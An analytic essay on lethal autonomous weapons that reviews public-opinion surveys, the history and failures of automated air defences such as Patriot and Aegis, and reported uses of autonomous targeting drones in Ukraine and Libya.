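Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, ran an early survey that later researchers built on. YouGov put her questions to 1,000 American adults in May 2013, and *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) reports the results. The first question explained that humans pilot drones, but that several nations were developing weapons that could make targeting and firing decisions "without a human in the loop". It then asked how people felt about the trend toward using such weapons in war. Of all respondents, 55% were opposed (39% of all respondents strongly), 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. A second question asked about a campaign for a treaty "requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life", which 53% supported and 19% opposed.

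Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found that opposition was higher among soldiers, veterans and military families than among the general public. It was highest among active-duty troops, even though the weapons are supposed to protect soldiers. Most of the Americans who favoured the weapons hoped they would save American lives, but active-duty personnel did not share this reasoning. Almost nobody in the survey shared Arkin's hope that the weapons might reduce war crimes. A sample of 1,000 adults contains few serving soldiers, so the findings about active-duty troops are suggestive at best.

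The largest polls come from the campaign against these weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the market research company Ipsos to survey people in 28 countries in December 2020. Ipsos told respondents that the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike existing drones. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that 62% opposed using them in war, 21% supported and 17% were unsure. Samples ranged from 500 to 1,000 people per country and represented the general population in 18 of the 28 countries.

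Ipsos had asked the same question twice before. Opposition was 56% in January 2017 and 61% in its 2018 survey of 26 countries, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019). The Stop Killer Robots campaign's website presents the change from 56% to 62% as growing opposition. That may explain some of the change, but the set of countries also changed between surveys, and opinion varies widely by country. In 2018, 78% of people in Turkey and 74% in South Korea were opposed, while half of Indians and 41% of Israelis supported the weapons. Opinion also differed by age. In the 2020 survey, 54% of people under 35 were opposed, compared with 69% of those aged 50 to 74 (Ipsos, *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*).

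Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons and let them give more than one. 66% said that the weapons "cross a moral line as machines should not be allowed to kill", 53% that they would be unaccountable, 42% that they might malfunction and 24% that they would be illegal. These answers are limited evidence of a taboo, or even of a moral objection that better engineering would not remove, because people can easily agree with a ready-made moral statement and Ipsos did not ask them to give anything up for it. Ipsos also did not ask how they felt about the same attack by a human, so some of the opposition may be to war in general.

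### What happens when the weapons have advantages

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a version of Carpenter's question that included reasons to support the weapons. He told some Americans that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives, and told others that foreign countries or armed groups were developing them. Opposition fell substantially when people were told the weapons were more useful than the alternatives. Fear that others were developing them also made people more willing to have their own country develop them. In a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*), Horowitz said that people's moral qualms go away when they hear that adversaries already have the technology.

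Carpenter objected to Horowitz's method in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. The dispute mattered legally because campaigners were citing her poll under the Martens Clause as evidence of what the public conscience dictates. Horowitz's added conditions do bias the question. Almost any act looks better when a survey mentions its benefits, and a question about troops whose lives are at stake is no longer only about conscience. Millar and Moon had already warned in *How to Engage the Public* (2015) that polls can bias people by describing a particular use of a weapon instead of the features that all such weapons share.

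Carpenter's plain question is the fairer measure of what people think is right, but Horowitz's version is the better guide to what they would tolerate, because a government that wants to use these weapons will certainly mention the troops and the rivals. His result is therefore more relevant to whether the norm would hold in a war, and it suggests that public opposition to the weapons could weaken.

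### Why people object

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka of Charles University in Prague tested the reasons separately in *Algorithmic Aversion* (2023). In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about an international force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force has learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and the commander has two drones to choose from. A human pilot decides what one drone hits, and a computer program decides for the other. They told different groups different things about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents.

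| What people read about the risk to civilians | Share who chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about which drone is riskier | 7% |
| The two drones are equally risky | about 13% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | about 60% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | about 65% |

The 7% figure is as published, and the other three are converted from the published odds ratios. The rise from 13% to 60% is hard to reconcile with a taboo, since a modest advantage in accuracy was enough to persuade nearly half of the sample.

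The last row is more encouraging for supporters of the norm. Making the piloted drone much riskier persuaded hardly anyone else to choose the autonomous one. About a third of people still chose the piloted drone, although they were told it was more likely to kill the wrong people. Some of them may not have believed the numbers, but the rest answered as people with a taboo would. Anyone who answered "neither" then had to pick one of the drones, so the 60% who chose the autonomous drone thought it was the better of the two but may not have approved of the strike at all.

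Beliefs about accuracy explain much of the initial opposition. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked a separate group of 300 Americans to guess how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target. On average, they guessed about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But people who thought the two drones were about equally risky still tended to prefer the piloted one, so accuracy was not their only concern.

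Responsibility, much discussed by philosophers, had no measurable effect on people's choices. Those who read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone. Only 8 of the 216 people who had read nothing about risk mentioned responsibility when explaining their choice. In another survey, 57% of 1,037 people agreed that legal accountability would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it.

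The dignity argument did slightly better. A month after the main experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the same people how far they agreed with statements such as "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". Those who agreed more strongly were more likely to have chosen the piloted drone, except in the groups where it was the riskier option. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% said it was less ethical for a program to kill someone than for a pilot to do it, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. No one who explained their choice in writing used the word "dignity", though one person came close to the argument by writing that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands". Campaigners might win more public support with wording like that.

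Horowitz has since moved some way toward the view that the objection is moral. In *Morally opposed*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two large US election surveys to sort people by whether their view was a moral conviction and whether it concerned the weapons themselves or their results. Moral conviction was common, but opponents had mixed reasons, and some people's attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

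Most of these experiments were on Americans, and many described the enemy as terrorists, which could make any weapon more acceptable. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues checked both problems with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*. Americans therefore do not seem to be unusual in accepting these weapons more readily when they are more accurate. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

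### Aversion to machines that make moral decisions

The reluctance extends beyond weapons. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies on driving, law, medicine and the military. People preferred that machines not make moral decisions in any of these fields. Bigman and Gray traced this partly to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel, which is roughly the second premise of the argument about acting for the right reasons. In two of the studies, people were averse even when the machine's decision had turned out well.

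Bigman and Gray then tried three ways of reducing this aversion: limiting the machine to giving advice, describing it as more capable of feeling, and describing it as more expert. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to remove altogether. This fits the Prague experiment, in which a third of people still rejected the more accurate drone. The findings date from before most people had talked at length with a chatbot, and beliefs about what machines can think or feel may have changed since.

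The advisory role matters most for weapons because software that proposes targets serves in that role. If people worry less when a human makes the final decision, their aversion will do little to restrain an army whose officers approve whatever the software recommends.

### How the wording changes the answer

Critics of the campaign called the phrase "killer robots" a scare tactic, as Duck of Minerva recounts. Carpenter tested this in 2013 by using the phrase with some people and "fully autonomous weapons" with others, and found no significant difference between the groups. The label seems to matter much less than the description of what the weapon does and to whom.

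The clearest evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which reports a survey that Ipsos carried out among 9,000 people in nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated how far they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Both scales ran from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint. The table gives average answers in four of the countries on the statement about human control and the three uses that involve lethal force.

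| Statement or use | US | UK | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines should never decide about life and death without human control (agreement) | 6.05 | 6.13 | 6.17 | 5.71 |
| AI identifies potential targets for future air strikes (appropriateness) | 4.85 | 4.67 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| AI suggests attack options during combat (appropriateness) | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
| An AI-controlled defence system detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention (appropriateness) | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

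The first and last rows are difficult to reconcile. Americans agreed almost as strongly as the scale allows that machines should never make such decisions, but they rated a machine that makes them as slightly more appropriate than inappropriate. The British average was the only one of the nine below the midpoint.

Some of the gap comes from the form of the questions. People tend to agree with statements that sound principled, and agreement is measured differently from appropriateness. More of the gap probably comes from the wording of the last row. "Defence system" suggests that someone else attacked first. "Enemy units" could be tanks or drones, and even if they are soldiers, the phrase keeps the reader from picturing one. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition. American answers about the defence system were also spread widely across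 the scale, which the averages don't show, and about a fifth of the sample gave no rating.

Even with this gentle wording, the autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, so people do notice when no human is involved. But the belief that AI benefits society predicted support for the autonomous system about four times as strongly as principled opposition predicted rejection of it. Across all six uses, principled opposition predicted almost nothing. People who saw AI as dangerous were somewhat more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country could not risk letting only its rivals have it.

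A survey taken at one time cannot show that liking AI causes people to accept its military uses. If liking AI does have that effect, support for the norm may depend partly on people's experiences with AI at work and at home.

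## Defensive weapons that must fire faster than a person can react

Automated defence systems like the one Jungherr and colleagues described to their respondents have existed for more than forty years. Navies and armies bought them because some attacks arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot.

### The time budget

A defender can use only the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a shot would still help:

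time available = (detection range − minimum intercept range) / closing speed

Once an incoming weapon is inside the minimum intercept range, it is too late to protect the target, either because the defending missile cannot turn sharply enough or because the wreckage would hit the target anyway. The times in the table don't account for this range, so they are slightly too long. With a minimum range of 2 km, the first two times would drop to 60 and 18 seconds.

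| Threat | Detected at | Closing speed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 20 km | 300 m/s | 67 seconds |
| Faster missile | 20 km | 1,000 m/s | 20 seconds |
| Rocket fired at a tank | 100 m | 300 m/s | A third of a second |

In that time a person has to notice the alarm, understand it, decide and act. Pressing a button at an expected signal takes about a quarter of a second, so the tank's crew would use nearly all their time before understanding anything. In 20 seconds a person can read a label on a screen and press a button, but can hardly check whether the label is right. In 67 seconds a practised crew might check one object with headquarters by radio, but they could not check ten.

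The defender's own delays also use up some of the time available to respond. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*, Russia's jet-powered attack drones reach 500 to 600 km/h, about three times the speed of the propeller-driven kind. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can cut a gun crew's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Fixed delays could explain why the time can fall to a tenth when the speed only triples. If a crew needs 21 seconds to turn the gun and aim, a slow drone that stays within reach for 81 seconds leaves them a minute to spare, while one three times as fast is within reach for 27 seconds and leaves them six.

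### How crews and machines divide the work

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and many other navies mount on ships. In automatic mode, it searches for incoming objects, works out from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship, and fires at those that do. The crew decides when to switch it on and can stop it. Aegis is a much larger system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Its crew can approve every shot or let it fire by itself at objects that meet rules the captain has set.

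Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft, has two modes. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on it for 35 years, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017). In semi-automatic mode it will not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In either mode the operator can abort the missile in flight.

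Tank protection systems fire without any action by the crew. Small radars on the tank detect a rocket, and if a computer calculates that it will hit, a launcher fires a countermeasure to destroy it a few metres away. The crew's only real choice comes earlier, when they might, for example, leave the system off while their own infantry are walking beside the tank.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 militaries use air defence systems. States have long accepted automation in such weapons because the weapons fire at objects rather than people, guard a ship, base or vehicle instead of hunting for targets, and have a human supervisor. US policy exempts these supervised defences from the special review that other autonomous weapons need.

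The best of these reasons is that the weapons fire at objects. A missile has no crew, so a machine that destroys one makes no lethal decision unless the fragments hit somebody. The fastest attacks are the easiest to judge, because nothing with a person aboard approaches a tank at 300 m/s from 100 metres away. Slower and more distant objects are harder to judge because they could be missiles or crewed aircraft.

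### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley thinks near-total automation suited that job. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic because Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for the other mode. The Army came out of the war very confident in Patriot, on poor evidence. According to official figures, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia, but Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put its overall success rate below 9%. The Army then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned against this kind of trust in 1992, in an unpublished paper. After the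 2003 war, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. As it began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's stored profile for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. A Patriot battery's screen showed such a missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

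The Royal Air Force inquiry, which the UK Ministry of Defence summarised in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes:

- The stored profile was very broad, because the programmers had based it on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not on those Iraq was known to have.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
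- The battery lacked the codes for an identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado did not answer on the encrypted signal either, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The rules for firing in self-defence were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabelled.
- The crew's training had taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" and had not covered false alarms.

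If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabeled the Tornado as its path changed. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from headquarters, but people decided to launch the missile.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before any shot. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, it switched on its seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

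*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation found two batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile and soldiers had broken launch procedures. The public summary did not explain how. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was undeserved because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The recommended reprimand is a real case that illustrates the worry that supervisors will be blamed even when they had little control.

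The Defense Science Board (2005) still judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles in the air, even very good software raises a lot of false alarms. If it had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false alarms and nine real ones, and a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. Two of Patriot's eleven actual engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

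The board recommended more operator control. The Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for anyone to ask permission, so Hawley says the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the harm the extra control might have done is unknown. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's labels, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews in tests still made similar mistakes when they faced something they had not trained for.

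### The Vincennes

People can make the same kind of mistake even when the machine is right. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, but its crew identified the aircraft and its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and Captain Rogers made his decision at 10:51. Those four minutes are more than three times the longest time in the table above. The crew took the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told Rogers that it was descending, although the Aegis display showed it climbing. Bode and Watts describe one possible source of the confusion. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet that was landing on a carrier, and Rogers did not know this. The airliner also failed to answer warnings,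 but this did not show that it was a fighter, because an airliner might ignore them just as easily. The radar's long range should have given the crew more time, but the ship was operating close to an airfield.

The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that stress had probably played a significant part. The Navy then did seven years of research and changed the displays.

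The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a computer that was wrong, an example of automation bias, while the crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct information from its own system. Both crews needed another source of information and time to use it, and simply telling them to trust the computer more or less would not have helped. An Iranian crew also lacked a second source and the time to use one in January 2020, when it shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts report that the crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar and could not reach its superiors.

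Better technology has not ended such accidents. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. The Navy's investigation found a rapid series of mistakes after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*.

### Have these weapons lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts think the damage goes beyond the accidents. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied four that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

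1. As designers automated more of the work, operators went from controlling the weapon to watching it.
2. People who only watch lose track of the situation, do not know how the software reaches its conclusions, and have seconds in which to object.
3. So in some engagements their control is meaningless, even if they can still press a button to stop the weapon.
4. States know about these problems and keep adding automation.
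5. By doing so they have come to accept, without ever saying so, that a diminished human role is appropriate.

If this is right, a government could promise "meaningful human control" in a treaty and mean only as much control as the Patriot crews had.

Hawley's experience supports much of this. Systems like Patriot have long had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the phrase. In practice, he says, officials thought that little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" would satisfy it, which is a fairly clear case of a definition being weakened to suit the weapon.

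The argument is weaker where it moves from bad supervision to a new norm. Bode and Watts chose their four cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often supervision fails. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. The military also took away Patriot's authority to fire in the middle of the war, which it probably would not have done if it had quietly accepted meaningless control.

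Others reply that automated defences work, and that more human involvement can make them worse. War on the Rocks cites ship self-defence as a case where having a person in the loop may be worse than having none. Hawley agrees that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot. He would accept near-autonomous defences if crews learned to expect errors and trained on hard cases, and if developers tested with real operators early enough to change the design. He says air traffic controllers and nuclear submarine crews maintain this constant wariness, but Patriot units did not. He also calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects, a view close to that of Bode and Watts.

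Both sides are partly right, because people can control these weapons at two different times. A person at the console can add very little in the last twenty seconds, but hours or days earlier, people can narrow the stored profile, set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, and decide when to switch on the automatic mode. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if someone had narrowed the profile properly. This earlier control can be enough for a ship on an empty sea facing missiles, but it is much less reassuring for a weapon that targets people.

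### Defence against massed drones

The time budget above is for a single threat. Russia attacks Ukraine with large numbers of Shaheds, long-range drones that explode on impact, so defenders must divide their time among them.

One Ukrainian defence against Shahed drones is an interceptor drone that needs a person only at the start. MaXon Systems developed the system, which takes target tracks from the country's radar network, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Next-generation interceptors* that an operator selects a target and gives the command to engage. The system then guides the interceptor to the target, and the interceptor recognises the Shahed, follows it and attacks. The ministry says this automates 95% of the process and has worked in combat in the Kharkiv region. Because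 a person picks each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous by the usual definition.

How long it stays that way depends on how many interceptors and targets each operator has to handle. Engineers in Ukraine are also working on ways for one person to manage several interceptors, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds*. Suppose a battery had 64 interceptors and 64 Shaheds came within reach over two minutes. A single operator would have less than two seconds for each Shahed, which is enough time to click but not to judge whether to fire. The obvious next step would be to let one click authorize fire on the whole raid, and the software would then select the targets.

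This is hard to object to when the targets are Shaheds, which carry no one. The risk to crewed aircraft is also lower than it was in Iraq, since Ukraine closed its skies to civilian flights in 2022, though its military pilots still fly. The greater concern may be the effect on the rules. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception, which is difficult to reconcile with the ministry's own description of its interceptor. The same article argues that once one side has swarms that attack without human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences.

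In the United States, the push for speed has so far focused on administrative approvals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 telling officials to treat delays in handling requests for counter-drone weapons as operational risks. The memo aimed to shorten safety reviews and to cut the time for approving tested software and equipment from months to days or weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

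Neither article reports any change to who approves a shot. But the memo covers bases and infrastructure inside the United States, where friendly and civilian aircraft vastly outnumber hostile drones, just as coalition aircraft outnumbered missiles over Iraq. If people must exercise most of their control over fast weapons before an alarm sounds, safety reviews are a large part of that control. Patriot's trouble with identification signals had shown up in many training exercises before 2003, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

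## Drones that choose their own targets without a radio link

Fast weapons leave people too little time to decide. The pilot of an attack drone may have plenty of time, but an enemy can block the pilot's commands by jamming the radio link.

Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, estimates that drones cause 70–80% of battlefield casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Many of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and a jammer drowns them out with noise. Jammers are often next to whatever they protect, and hills and buildings block more of the signal as the drone descends. So the pilot tends to lose contact in the last few hundred metres, when steering matters most.

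Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months from late 2024. He came away "a bit disillusioned" and complained that the drones were easily jammed. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance largely solved this problem soon after he left. It was widely installed on FPV drones in 2025. Larger fixed-wing drones, which can reach about 150 miles behind the front, followed in 2026 and began hitting Russian supply convoys that spring. Kirichenko says AI raised the accuracy of FPV strikes from 30–50% to around 80%.

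With terminal guidance, a drone can continue toward a target its pilot has chosen even if the radio link fails. This doesn't help if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target, or if the pilot is dead. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that drone pilots have become prime targets. A drone that needs no pilot after launch lets its crew leave before the enemy finds them.

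Drones can also avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video without radio but limits their range, or by flying to coordinates entered before launch, which works for a building but not for a moving truck. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, attacking moving targets far behind the front requires either a good communications network, such as Starlink's satellites, or a weapon that finds targets by itself. An army without such a network therefore has another reason to want autonomous weapons.

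### From guiding the drone to choosing the target

A drone attack can be divided into six stages. The table shows who or what carries out each stage when a pilot uses terminal guidance and when the drone chooses its own target.

| Stage | What happens | Terminal guidance | Autonomous target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to an area | The drone goes where people expect to find targets | Pilot | Software, on a route set before launch |
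| Navigate by landmarks | The drone compares the ground below with stored pictures to work out where it is | Pilot, from the video | Software |
| Detect | Something in the picture stands out from the background | Pilot, sometimes with software's help | Software |
| Classify | The object gets a label, such as "truck" or "person" | Pilot, sometimes with software's help | Software |
| Select | One object becomes the target | Pilot | Software |
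| Strike | The drone keeps the target in view and flies into it | Software | Software |

Automating navigation is old and not very controversial. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were navigating by matching pictures of the ground in the 1980s. Molfar says the equipment for this on Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile weighs about 20 kg, and that a computer the size of a credit card can now do the same job. Automated navigation takes the weapon to a place that a person chose, but doesn't determine who is killed there.

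Classification is newer. Kramer explains that the software learns from thousands of example images until it can recognise categories such as "river", "military truck" or "person". It labels objects by their resemblance to those examples. The label "person" doesn't indicate whether someone is a soldier, or whether a soldier is trying to surrender.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of terminal guidance by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose drones dozens of military units use. The system takes over for the last 500 metres. In the test, a pilot flew the drone over a field, picked out a car that an employee was driving, and waited for a red flash showing that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The head of the test team told NPR that humans select the target.

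A module that steers a drone into a moving vehicle need not have found the vehicle or decided to attack it, but people often confuse this kind of guidance with a drone that chooses its own targets. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that it had tested guidance modules from seven manufacturers against moving ground targets, and that six had passed. The headline of the report by Шподарева (2026), *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*, means "Drones with AI find and destroy targets by themselves".

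The norm depends on whether a person or the drone selects the target, but the technical difference between the two kinds of drone is small. Molfar argues that once software can detect and classify targets and an operator only confirms its choice, an army can make the drone fully autonomous without new hardware or software by no longer asking the operator to confirm.

Drones could also start choosing their own targets without anyone quite intending it. Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to a truck, the link fails, and the truck drives behind a barn. If the drone abandons the attack, it hits nothing the pilot didn't choose. If it keeps searching and dives at the next truck to come out, it may hit a different truck with different people in it. An engineer might add that feature simply to stop drones from losing their targets.

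### The Harpy and the Kargu-2

Autonomous target selection is easiest to establish for the Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radar transmitters. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), also intended it for use against mobile missile launchers, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017). IAI calls the Harpy "fully autonomous" in its brochure (2025) and also advertises that a crew can launch it without knowing where the radar is.

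The Harpy's maker, IAI, advertises its autonomy. The evidence that the Harpy has killed anyone autonomously is less direct, but it probably has, since IAI boasts of "unmatched mission success in combat" and radars usually have crews. It has attracted relatively little outrage, perhaps because few civilian objects emit signals like those of the military radars it targets.

The case of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, is much less clear. It became famous through *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), the cover letter for the UN panel's final report to the Security Council. One paragraph of the report covers fighting near Tripoli in March 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government routed those of the warlord Khalifa Haftar.

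In the paragraph that the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes, the panel claims that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. The panel names the weapons as uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, which are drones that circle before they strike. It also claims that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

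This is less than most headlines suggested. The word "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom, and "remotely engaged" sounds more like a drone with a pilot. The second claim is about the weapons' programming and doesn't establish that any particular strike lacked an operator. KPBS (2021) notes that the Kargu-2 can work either manually or autonomously. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) point out that the panel never said for certain that anyone died, and the manufacturer denies that the drone attacked autonomously. It is quite possible that a drone attacked autonomously in Libya, but any claim that such an attack killed someone is a guess.

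### The test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar

Someone in the industry has clearly described the 2024 Ukrainian test, but little other evidence supports the account.

The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center and described the test to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. dev.ua reports that they covered 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which the software searched for targets by itself. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Nobody could see video from the drones or call them back.

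There was no video, so nobody watched the drones kill anyone. Pilots sent other drones afterwards to look, and concluded from the footage that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Artillery or a piloted drone might have killed the soldiers instead. But if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, finding bodies and a wrecked truck where ten armed drones had just been searching for targets is reasonable circumstantial evidence that those drones were responsible.

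Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and engage targets without a person. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). Kokhanovskyy also sells drones and has an interest in making them sound deadly. But he had little to gain by inventing a story that embarrasses his government at its own embassy's event. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the story, "if true", the most concrete confirmation so far that a machine has killed a person by its own decision.

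By all accounts the test happened only once. One academic told New Scientist that it must have shown that drones do better with humans in the loop. That is plausible, but InternetUA points out that nobody knows how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots. It also notes that an order to attack anything in an area puts civilians and friendly troops at risk. An army might drop the idea because of that risk even if the drones had performed well.

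The way the story came out may matter as much for the norm as the deaths do. An industry figure, with no sign of embarrassment, described killing without human supervision to a journalist as a product that worked. That comes close to openly defending the forbidden act, though the defence came from a company and not a government.

### The V2U and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Most public information about Russia's V2U drone comes from Ukraine's military intelligence agency. Kohanets summarises the agency's findings in *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. The drone can search for and select targets on its own, and it navigates by comparing live video with stored photographs of the ground, because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable. Russian forces have used it mainly in the Sumy region. But the V2U also has a manual mode,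 in which a pilot flies it over Ukraine's mobile phone network using a local SIM card. The agency's inventory of parts is good evidence of what the drone can do, but it can't show which mode a V2U was in when it hit something.

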